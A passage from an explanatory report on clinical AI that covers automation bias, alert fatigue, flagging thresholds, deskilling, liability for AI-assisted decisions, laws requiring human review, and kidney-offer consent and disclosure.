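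Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in working clinics. The researchers compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help and found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They concluded that doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's content. The comparison did not test how doctors would respond to a serious error.

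### What helps reviewers notice errors

The evidence that explaining a recommendation helps staff catch errors is poor. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023), clinicians read patient vignettes alongside predictions from AI models, some of them deliberately biased. The biased predictions made clinicians less accurate, and adding explanations did not solve the problem.

Language models can write much more persuasive explanations than the systems of that period. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites research in which such explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations themselves contained errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research that found an explanation is most useful when checking it takes less work than solving the problem alone. A nurse can check an insulin formula with a calculator, but checking a fluent paragraph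 about why a patient probably has pneumonia may take as much expertise as making the diagnosis.

Training has clearer benefits. In an earlier trial, a course on using AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points, according to KAUST. But the flawed advice still misled many of the 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial, all of whom had completed training. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the damage.

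Warnings about specific cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 72 trained doctors. The doctors again received ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour based on the average of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

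Because the doctors received both kinds of warning, the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light also gave them a second opinion from other models, which may be better at spotting errors that a researcher has planted than errors they would make themselves. If all the models make the same error, the light could be green despite it.

Reviewers can also record their own decision before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. But CORA's users had all answered first, and many still gave up a correct answer when the citations looked convincing. With this method, an AI also saves doctors little time, because they still work through every case from the beginning.

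### Why staff dismiss alerts

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and unusual doses, and doctors dismiss most of these routine alerts. This behavior can develop in much the same way as automation bias, although it looks like the opposite.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 alerts warn of a dangerous prescription. A doctor who dismisses all 1,000 will be right 98% of the time but miss every dangerous prescription. In the example at the start of this section, a reviewer who accepted every AI decision would be right 97% of the time but miss all 30 errors. Experience reinforces both habits because they fail only when a patient is in danger.

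Whether doctors ignore or accept an algorithm's output depends on which response is easier and has usually been right. When an alert interrupts a doctor who has already chosen a drug, it is easier to carry on, whereas accepting a drafted diagnosis or dose saves the doctor work. Human-factors researchers call neglect of a useful aid "disuse", and *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are a common cause.

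The form of the alert matters too. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied doctors who used AI to find growths in the bowel. Some found the AI's sound signal disturbing but did not mind the boxes it drew on the screen, although false markings could be tiring.

Doctors can also make poor use of advice that is mostly good. In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but doctors using the AI were still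 not reliably better than the AI alone.

A hospital can reduce false alarms by flagging fewer patients, but it will then miss some who need help.

### How many patients to flag

*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) works out how many patients a system should flag when staff have limited time and do not always respond. In the model, staff can check at most M of N patients. An unflagged patient comes forward for a check with probability p₀, perhaps because a colleague is worried. A flag raises the probability to p₀ + Δ. If more than M patients come forward, staff check a random selection of them.

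Each patient also has a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability of needing treatment. If the system flags a share s of patients, then

number checked = the smaller of N · (p₀ + Δ · s) and M,

and the total benefit is the number checked multiplied by the average value of the patients who come forward. Flagging too few patients leaves staff with unused time. If the system flags too many, less urgent patients crowd out those who need help most.

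The researchers illustrate this with 100 patients whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each patient has a 10% chance of coming forward if unflagged and a 60% chance if flagged. The table applies the formula to their example, assuming the AI ranks everyone perfectly. Benefit is the expected number of checked patients who need treatment.

| Share flagged | Patients who come forward | Benefit with 20 checks available | Benefit with 40 checks available |
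|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 20% | 20 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 25 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
| 40% | 30 | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| 60% | 40 | 13.0 | 26.0 |
| 80% | 50 | 11.6 | 23.2 |

With 20 checks available, the best choice is to flag about 30% of patients. With 40, it is to flag 60%.

The main result is that the best share is the larger of two values. The first is the share that just fills the available time, (M/N − p₀)/Δ, which is 20% with 20 checks and 60% with 40. The second is the share that gives the highest average value per check, which is about 29% in this example regardless of capacity.

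Flagging more patients than staff can check can make sense because some unflagged patients also come forward, and they are less likely to need treatment. Flagging more of the high-risk patients improves their chance of getting a check that would otherwise go to someone at lower risk. If no unflagged patients came forward, the hospital should flag only enough people to fill the available time.

A hospital cannot choose a good threshold from the AI's accuracy alone, because the right threshold also depends on how many staff are working and how they respond. It may differ between a day shift and a night shift.

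The researchers tested the rule in a simulation using records from eight hospitals in the NewYork-Presbyterian system, with one physician assistant watching 200 patients per shift for signs of sepsis. Fixed thresholds that flagged the top 20% or 40% of patients lost up to 40% of the achievable benefit. The best AI model also depended on staffing. When the assistant had time for only 10 to 30 checks, a model with a lower overall accuracy score (0.806 against 0.826) identified up to 22.8% more sepsis cases because it did better at the thresholds that mattered in those conditions.

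These results depend on estimates of how staff respond, which came from discussions with a clinician, not measurements. Patients also come forward at random in the basic model, whereas a good nurse would try to see the sickest first. The researchers examined this second case and found that their rule still worked well unless staff had very little time.

Alert fatigue is a more serious problem for the rule. In the model, staff respond to 60% of flags however many they receive, but in practice staff who get too many may start to ignore the system. In the example with 20 checks, suppose raising the share flagged from 20% to 30% reduced a flagged patient's chance of coming forward from 60% to 50%. Flagging 30% would then give a benefit of 13.8 instead of 14.2, slightly less than the 14.0 from flagging 20%. A hospital that uses the rule should therefore keep measuring how staff respond after it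 changes the threshold.

### Whether staff lose skills

Staff who rely on an AI may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the colon in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those that doctors performed without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.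 Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they could not tell whether busier doctors had rushed.

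The results on days with AI are also puzzling, because trials usually find that such systems raise detection. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived. The doctors' own performance may have fallen too far for the AI to make up the difference, or a change in patients or workload may have reduced detection on all days. The researchers lean towards the first explanation and point out that, if they are right, trials that compare AI days with ordinary days may overstate the benefit of AI.

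A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
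| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first and last periods, although the trial was too small to rule out a moderate decline. The less experienced doctors also had more than a year of extra practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may pay less attention while they are used to having help and recover once it is gone. The Polish result is more relevant to a hospital whose system fails for an afternoon, because staff would have no time to readjust.

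Trainees who use AI may never learn to work without it. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, calls this "never-skilling" and recommends regular practice with the AI turned off. Early evidence from colonoscopy is more encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality, but the study included only six doctors.

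How far this applies to treatment decisions is uncertain. Spotting a growth on a screen is a visual skill that these doctors use many times a day. A nurse who no longer calculates insulin doses may forget how to do the arithmetic but still recognise when a patient's glucose is dangerously low, and recognising that matters more when the software is wrong.

### The work that remains

When an algorithm takes over a calculation or a ranking, staff still have to collect the data, explain the result, handle cases the algorithm does not fit and deliver the care. For example, the assessor who fills in a care questionnaire may be the only person the patient can ask about a cut in care hours.

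The cases that an AI leaves to doctors are often the hardest, so the share of doctors' time it saves may be smaller than the share of cases it handles. Suppose an AI handles 720 of 1,000 prescription renewals and passes the other 280 to doctors. If a routine renewal takes a doctor two minutes and a complicated one takes eight, the AI removes 72% of the cases but only 39% of the work. If doctors also spend a minute reviewing each of the AI's 720 renewals, the saving falls to about 20%.

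Doctors still tend to expect AI to lighten their workload. In *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven German hospital doctors who had used an AI system for choosing antibiotics in sepsis. All seven expected AI to save time, and some hoped to spend that time with patients. One said that looking at, summarising and interpreting data took up much of the working day.

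Most of the doctors did not expect to lose their clinical autonomy, and all of them thought AI should not replace doctors as decision-makers. Some worried about pressure to cut costs. One imagined that health insurers would push hospitals to follow the AI's advice. A few said they would doubt their own competence if the AI disagreed with them, and a few wanted to understand how it reached its conclusions. The interviews took place in 2024 and were mainly meant to test the questions, so they show what can worry doctors but not how common each worry is.

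Whether staff feel relief or pressure also depends on what happens when they disagree with the algorithm. Nurses welcomed insulin software they could usually overrule, while former NaviHealth case managers described pressure to stay close to the number of days the algorithm predicted. If managers treat each override as a failure, staff will learn to accept recommendations they believe are wrong, and the low override rate will make the algorithm look more accurate than it is.

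## Who answers for harm

Staff who rarely override an algorithm may still take the blame when it goes wrong. Suppose an intensive-care patient had a glucose level of 115 mg/dL an hour ago, and the new reading is 300. The nurse enters it, and an insulin program with a fixed multiplier of 0.02 raises the dose from 1.1 to 4.8 units an hour. She sets the pump to that rate. But she had taken the sample from a line that was also carrying glucose solution, so the reading was far too high. The patient's glucose falls dangerously low, and he suffers brain damage. A careful colleague might have noticed the jump and repeated the test.

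Moral responsibility, legal liability and accountability are separate matters here. Moral responsibility concerns who, if anyone, deserves blame. Legal liability concerns who has to compensate the patient. Accountability is the duty to answer for what one did or failed to do, a definition that Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) adopt in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*.

The hospital may have to pay even if its managers did nothing wrong, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence. The software company may owe the patient nothing, but only its engineers may be able to explain why the program accepted a jump from 115 to 300. The nurse should explain what she saw and did, even if she is not to blame.

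### Whether anyone is responsible

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does, a problem known as the responsibility gap. He reasoned that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could control and foresee it. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict its behaviour, but a learning machine's behaviour depends on its experience. Neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do, so blaming either of them would be unfair.

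The nurse's case has no such gap, because several people could have prevented the harm. The program is a one-line formula, and its designers could have made it prompt for a second test after an implausible jump. The hospital could have insisted on that feature before buying the program, and the nurse could have repeated the test without being prompted.

The argument is stronger if a neural network trained on past records sets the dose, because perhaps nobody could have predicted that particular dose. But the designers and the hospital could predict that the network would sometimes be wrong. They still chose to use it, and they decided how thoroughly to test it and whether to cap its doses. They are responsible for those decisions. If they all took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the harm. Even then, the hospital or an insurer could compensate the patient, and the people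 involved could explain what happened.

### When people blame the algorithm for their own choices

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine used an algorithm to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. It selected only seven of more than 1,300 residents and fellows, the doctors in training who did much of the work on Covid wards. When they protested, Stanford's leaders blamed a complex algorithm.

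*MIT Technology Review* reported at the time that the algorithm was a short set of rules that people had written. It did not learn or change by itself. Staff got points for their age and for the rate of infection in their job and department. Residents missed out on points because they tended to be young and, since they rotated between departments, had no fixed location to enter. Anyone who had counted the residents on the list before its release would have seen the problem, and residents alleged that leaders had known about it for days. Stanford apologised and revised the plan.

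The main reply to the responsibility gap is that designers, hospitals and payers choose these systems and should answer for their choices. The Stanford case supports this reply. An insurer that tells case managers to stay close to an algorithm's predictions, as nH Predict's owner did, has also chosen how much discretion those managers have.

A hospital could object that it can't inspect a company's software, and the company could object that it can't control how the hospital staffs its wards. Each should therefore answer for what it could have changed. The table applies this principle to the insulin case.

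| Who | What they could have changed | What they should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | Whether the program questions implausible readings | Why it accepted a jump from 115 to 300 |
| Hospital | Which program to buy, how to train staff and how many patients each nurse has | What testing it did, and whether nurses had time to repeat a test |
| Nurse | How she took the sample and whether she repeated the test | What she saw and why she went ahead |

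*Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI* (Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers, found significant gaps in research on the responsibility of organisations such as hospitals. About a third of the papers were mainly about transparency and explainability. Explaining how a model reached its answer helps little if the harm came from understaffing.

### Why blame falls on the person nearest the patient

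The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to a system's failure may absorb the blame and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the attention went to the operators' mistakes.

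Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to the law in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. A heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine, and they argue that clinicians may draw liability away from everyone else involved in an AI system. They compare clinicians with drivers of partly automated cars. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to do anything useful.

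Their argument depends on which claim is easiest for an injured patient to win in England:

- **A claim based on the clinician's negligence** needs relatively little evidence. The employer is liable for the clinician's mistake, so there is money to pay compensation.
- **A product liability claim against the software company** requires the patient to identify and prove a defect, which may take expensive experts. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, software supplied without hardware appears not to count as a product at all.
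- **A claim by the clinician for a contribution from the company** meets the same difficulties, and the company's contract may exclude it.

A lawyer for the brain-damaged patient would therefore probably start with the nurse's mistake. The hospital would pay, but only after a finding that she was at fault.

*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* gives two reasons why it is not enough for the hospital to pay. A lawsuit can still damage a clinician's career and personal life. And if software companies are rarely liable, they have little financial reason to make their products safer than the market demands. A regulator can stop a dangerous doctor from practising, but no comparable system removes poor software companies.

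Lawton and colleagues show what the legal incentives are, but they do not count court cases, so they cannot show how often clinicians have taken the blame for an AI's error. A patient can also sue a hospital directly for poor training or unsafe systems. The nurse may deserve some blame if any competent nurse would have questioned the reading and she had the time and equipment to repeat the test. The argument that staff are scapegoats is most convincing when they could not reasonably have spotted or corrected the error.

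Lawton and colleagues suggest that an AI could predict the results of several treatments instead of recommending one. The clinician and patient would then make a real decision together, and the clinician could more fairly accept liability for it. That could work well when a patient is deciding whether to start insulin. It is less practical for an hourly dose, where the program is useful mainly because it produces a single number.

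### Following or rejecting AI advice under negligence law

Negligence law usually compares what a clinician did with what a reasonable colleague would have done. In *JAMA*, the law professor Nicholson Price and colleagues analyzed what this means for doctors who use AI. The table shows how a US court would probably see the four possible cases in which the treatment a doctor chose harmed the patient.

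| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Treatment given | Likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | Follows it | Usual | No |
| Usual treatment | Rejects it | Unusual | Yes |
| Unusual treatment | Follows it | Unusual | Yes |
| Unusual treatment | Rejects it | Usual | No |

A doctor's liability depends on the treatment, not on whether the doctor followed the AI's advice. The legally safest way for a doctor to use AI is therefore to confirm the usual treatment, even though AI may be most valuable when it recommends something better. HealthExec reports that Price and colleagues expect this to change, and that they think courts will accept reliance on AI as a defence for unusual treatment well before they hold doctors liable for rejecting its advice.

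The nurse's case shows that "usual treatment" can be ambiguous. If every nurse in the hospital follows the program, she gave the usual dose. But the patient's lawyer would argue that a reasonable nurse also repeats a test when the result is implausible. Following an algorithm is a weaker defence when the nurse gave it incorrect data.

#### What mock jurors think

Juries decide many US malpractice cases, and ordinary people may judge doctors differently than lawyers do. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) randomly assigned 2,000 US adults to read one of four scenarios like those in the table, in which a doctor's decision harmed a patient. When the AI recommended the usual treatment, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than doctors who rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual treatment, participants did not favour doctors who rejected it. They were therefore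 more willing to excuse a doctor who followed unusual advice than the legal analysis suggests.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist whom a patient had sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, 73% when an AI had found the bleed, and 50% when the AI had missed it too. An AI's warning can thus become evidence against a doctor who dismissed it, while its agreement protects the doctor only slightly.

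Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the 73% to 49%. A hospital that measures its tools' error rates may therefore help its staff defend a reasonable override. Both experiments used short written scenarios, but real jurors also hear expert witnesses, receive a judge's instructions and discuss the case with each other.

#### What clinicians expect

Many clinicians assume they will be liable. For *Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?*, Huang, George and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 doctors at a hospital in Vellore, India, and 15 at a centre for infectious diseases in Singapore. Most thought doctors would be liable for following an AI's advice on antibiotics, because they made the final decision. Others thought the hospital should take responsibility if it made the system mandatory. A senior resident in Singapore said responsibility depended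 on whether the software had a "hard stop", a point where it prevents the doctor from continuing. Without one, the resident said, the doctor could override the AI and would be responsible.

Some clinicians fear that merely having access to a prediction will make them liable. In *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, one clinician asked what would happen if a patient with a high score died while the clinician was off sick. This clinician felt safer when the whole team could see the score. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist expected to be at fault if they trusted the machine and a patient died.

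These interviews record clinicians' beliefs and don't show how courts would rule. But the argument for shifting liability to the hospital when a system is mandatory is sound. If the nurse could not change the dose, the hospital controlled it and should be directly liable, without anyone having to prove that she was negligent. She would still be responsible for taking the blood sample properly. The same reasoning applies to an advisory system if managers punish staff for overriding it, because staff are then not really free to do so.

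Some legal systems already hold the institution liable. Zhang (2026) explains in *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* that medical liability there normally depends on fault, but a hospital pays when its staff cause harm by failing to inform a patient properly. Zhang proposes linking liability for AI to how much of the decision the system makes.

### How Utah assigns responsibility

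Utah had to decide who would answer for prescriptions that a doctor might not see until later. In its agreement with Doctronic, the state's licensing division promised not to treat the AI's renewals as unlawful conduct if the company kept to the terms. It also promised not to discipline a doctor or other provider whose only role was as the named prescriber.

That second promise applies only if the provider does not deal directly with the patient or with another provider. A doctor who phoned a patient to check a worrying answer could therefore lose the protection. The rule makes sense if it is meant to protect people who had no real part in the decision, but it may discourage providers from getting involved.

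The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells patients that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". The standards may still exist, but that description is hard to reconcile with the state's agreement not to enforce some of them against the doctor whose name is on the prescription.

The promises bind only the licensing division. Patients can still sue, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made Doctronic agree to cover any claims against the state that arise from its work. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* notes that the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm. The State of Utah later told the medical board that an update would clarify liability, and the AI office now says that companies may not broadly disclaim it.

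The office also says that, before enrolling patients, companies must either insure themselves against malpractice involving the AI or set aside their own money. The original Doctronic agreement required adequate financial resources but did not mention insurance. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy covering the AI, according to Fortune (2026), and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk".

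Insurance helps only if somebody is liable. Normally, the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for problems with it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has brought them such a case. Even if the company is liable, one that insures itself cannot pay claims if it runs out of money.

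A harmed patient also needs evidence. The agreement requires Doctronic to log each step of the AI's decisions and report any harm it learns about. But it exempts the AI from a telehealth rule on keeping medical records and giving patients access to them. Public Citizen (2026), a US consumer group that backed the medical board's call for a halt, told the state that patients may struggle to find out what happened or who is responsible. The group wants companies to keep accessible records of what information the AI used, what it recommended and how the clinician responded. With those records, a patient harmed by a renewal could tell whether the AI missed a warning sign or a doctor dismissed one.

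### Laws that require a human decision

Several US states have responded to insurers' algorithms by requiring a person to make the decision. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may still use AI, but only if it uses the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not just data about groups.

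Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed similar laws. Arizona requires a medical director to review a proposed denial personally and use independent judgement. Texas goes further and prohibits insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make any part of an adverse decision.

These laws generally do not cover Medicare Advantage or health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law governs both. Requiring human review is also not enough on its own. Medicare's rules already required a health professional to review denials based on medical need, and the dispute over nH Predict still arose.

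Bagave and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems for human oversight, so that people can intervene to prevent or reduce harm. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its outputs and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

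High-risk systems include AI that helps public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare, and many AI-based medical devices. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the deadline for eligibility systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Even after those dates, the Act may not cover a simple formula like the one in the nurse's case, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

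### Claims against software companies in the EU

A new EU directive makes it easier to sue the company that made the software. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so an insulin program a hospital bought earlier will generally stay under the old rules.

The directive deals with several of the obstacles that Lawton and colleagues described. Software counts as a product, with or without hardware. A company can be liable for defects caused by its updates or by the system's continued learning. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if the patient has shown that one is likely but technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove. The patient does not have to prove that the company was careless.

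In the nurse's case, the patient could argue that an insulin program is defective if it accepts an implausible reading without a warning. The nurse's mistake would not reduce what the company owed him, although the company might later try to recover some of the money from the hospital. He would no longer need to bring his claim mainly against her.

The directive covers injury and damage to property or data, so it would not help a patient who lost only money when an insurer stopped paying for care. It also does not apply in England, where the 1987 Act still governs such claims.

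### Whether a signature gives control

A human signature gives the patient a person to question and a place to start a complaint. But it does not show that the person who signed could have changed the decision.

In an essay for KevinMD (2026), a doctor who used to give independent medical opinions under Texas law said that real review requires a framework for judging the case, the records, enough time to compare them and the authority to reach a different conclusion. Without these, the doctor wrote, a clinician is liable as a reviewer but lacks the means to review.

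Time is the easiest of these to measure. In an eight-hour day, a clinician can sign 480 denials at one minute each or 48 at ten minutes each. An insurer that proposes 4,800 denials a day would need ten clinicians at the faster speed and 100 at the slower one. Neither California's law nor the AI Act sets a minimum time, so an insurer can save money by choosing the faster speed. Regulators could check whether insurers do this by asking for the time spent on each case and how often reviewers disagreed with the algorithm.

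A low rate of disagreement does not prove that reviewers are checking the algorithm's decisions, so regulators could insert cases with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. They could also check whether staff who often disagreed lost bonuses or their jobs, which would suggest that staff had little real authority to reject the algorithm's decisions.

The nurse would have had more control if the screen had shown the 115 next to the 300 and she had been free to delay the new dose while she repeated the test. If the hospital gave her too many patients to do that, or counted the delay against her, its managers should answer for that decision even though her name is on the chart.

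## Consent, notice and the right to challenge

A patient's signature, like a clinician's, means little unless the signer could have refused. Whether patients can refuse depends on what they are agreeing to.

A surgeon can explain the risks and alternatives of a kidney transplant to a man on the waiting list and ask him to agree to the operation. This is consent to a treatment, and it works because he can say no and stay on dialysis. His doctors could also ask whether he minds a computer program setting his insulin dose after the operation. This is consent to how a treatment is chosen. He can refuse as long as there is another method, such as a nurse using a printed table. Patients in Utah's pilots have a similar choice because they can ask for a doctor.

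He has no such choice about the rule that ranks him against other patients. He could join the list at a second hospital, where surgeons might accept kidneys that the first hospital's surgeons refuse, but the same national rule would rank him there. Unless a living donor comes forward, refusing the ranking means giving up the transplant. Agreeing under those conditions shows only that he wants a kidney, and he may still think the rule is unfair.

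A rationing rule would fail if every patient could veto it. Suppose ten patients each need a kidney, only three are available, and the rule favours those who have waited longest. The seven who miss out might prefer a rule based on age. But seven patients would miss out under that rule too, and they would have just as much reason to refuse it.

A shared rule therefore has to be acceptable for some reason other than each patient's consent. In the late 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a standard called accountability for reasonableness. Under this standard, people who limit care should publish their reasons, use only reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, and give patients a way to challenge decisions and get them revised. On this view, the man with kidney failure cannot opt out of the ranking, but he can demand to know how it affects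 him and demand that mistakes be corrected.

### What kidney patients agree to

US policy requires patients' consent for one part of the process. Transplant programmes must get a patient's written consent before the patient can receive offers of kidneys with a KDPI above 85% (OPTN, 2016). This requirement still applied in 2026.

The KDPI is a percentile based on facts about the donor, such as age, diabetes and kidney function. A kidney at 85% has a higher expected risk of failure than 85% of the kidneys recovered in a reference year.

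Patients consent to a category of kidneys, often long before one becomes available, and their answer can depend on how staff ask. *Improving Consent Rate for High Kidney Donor Profile Index Kidneys* reports that the consent rate at one transplant centre rose from 6% in October 2017 to 10% by the end of December. In that time, staff wrote a handout, began discussing these kidneys at patients' first evaluation and added them to the checklist for putting patients on the waiting list. Staff also reconciled their database with the national one, so some of the rise may reflect better records.

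Patients who decline a high-KDPI kidney may be more likely to die than those who accept one. *Consequences of Turning Down High KDPI Kidney Organ Offers*, by Motter, Liyanage and colleagues, compared the two groups. For kidneys with a KDPI of 80 to 95%, the risk of death within five years was 18.7% for patients who accepted and 27.2% for those who declined. For the poorest kidneys, with a KDPI of 96 to 100%, it was 22.2% and 27.4%. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but patients who accept may still be healthier in ways that were not recorded.

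Even a patient who has consented may not get the kidney they would have chosen. The American Society of Nephrology (2026) warned that some patients would accept a lower-quality kidney to leave dialysis sooner, but that the professionals who respond to kidney offers often do not consider this preference.

### Offers that patients never hear about

A transplant programme can decline a kidney for a patient without telling the patient about the offer or the reason for refusing it. Husain, King and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes*, studied 280,041 US adults who received at least one offer between 2008 and 2015. They excluded kidneys that were never transplanted, so every refused kidney in the study went to a patient lower on the match run.

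By the end of 2015, 9.3% of these patients had died while waiting, and 21.2% had left the list without a transplant. Those who died had received a median of 16 offers over 651 days, compared with 17 over 422 days for those who got a kidney from a deceased donor. Programmes attributed 92.6% of refusals to the quality of the organ or donor and only 2.6% to the patient. Even for the best tenth of kidneys, they gave quality as the reason for 87% of refusals.

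Most of the patients who died had several chances of a transplant that they probably never knew about. The figures do not prove that refusals caused the deaths, because a kidney that suits one patient may be wrong for another, and patients who wait longer receive more offers.

Refusal rates also depend heavily on the hospital. *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior* describes Choi and colleagues' study of 9,628 US heart patients. After adjustment for differences in donors, patients and geography, centres' acceptance rates for hearts offered to their top-ranked patients ranged from 12.3% to 61.5%. Each 10% increase in a centre's acceptance rate was associated with a 27% lower death rate on the waiting list, and patients did no worse after their transplants.

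The kidney specialist Syed Ali Husain, who led the 2019 study, said in ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026) that patients at some centres get a kidney about 16 times as fast as patients at others. A patient who knew that their programme was unusually cautious about accepting offers could join another programme's waiting list or ask their own to explain its decisions. Allyson Hart, who helped design a public tool for comparing centres, said that this conversation sometimes leads a programme to accept more offers.

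### The attempt to require disclosure

In *Radical Transparency to Improve Equity in the Kidney Allocation System*, Husain, Adler and Mohan (2023) proposed sending patients a regular report, perhaps every quarter, of the offers they had received and what happened to each organ. They accepted that programmes could not consult patients about every offer in real time, but argued that a report would add little work because the transplant system already collects the data.

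In December 2025 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) proposed a similar rule for hospitals in its Increasing Organ Transplant Access Model, a compulsory trial that ties payments to kidney programmes' performance. From July 2027, the hospitals would have had to send a report every six months to Medicare patients who had waited at least three years. The report would have included the number of donors whose kidneys each patient had been offered, the reasons for refusing them and the number that went to somebody else.

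Many hospitals and professional groups objected that staff would have to assemble the data by hand from several sources, and that patients might find the reasons confusing or distressing. Supporters replied that patients had a right to the information, and some wanted it sooner than three years. One suggested that OPTN run a personal online portal, which would spare the hospitals most of the work.

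CMS dropped the requirement on 1 June 2026 in *Medicare Program; Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* (2026). The agency said the infrastructure to limit the burden did not yet exist, and that it might return to the idea.

The worry about burden is reasonable if each hospital has to write its own reports, but a central portal would largely remove it. The worry about confusion is weaker, because the typical patient in Husain and colleagues' data received roughly four to seven offers every six months, which is few enough to list. The number may be much higher now that procurement staff send offers to a hundred or more patients at once, so a report might have to leave out kidneys that nobody used or offers far down the match run. The standard reasons would also need more detail, because "organ quality" covers nine refusals in ten and so explains little.

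CMS kept two smaller requirements. At least every six months, participating hospitals must review with each Medicare patient the kinds of kidney the patient is willing to accept, unless the patient declines. If one of these patients becomes ineligible for offers, the hospital must tell them within ten days, including why and how to become eligible again, according to CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access Performance Year 2 Model Update* (2026). This notice may not reach every patient whose offers are stopped, because patients stayed officially active when centres stopped their offers by asking for donors aged 98 or 99.

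### Whether doctors should disclose the use of AI

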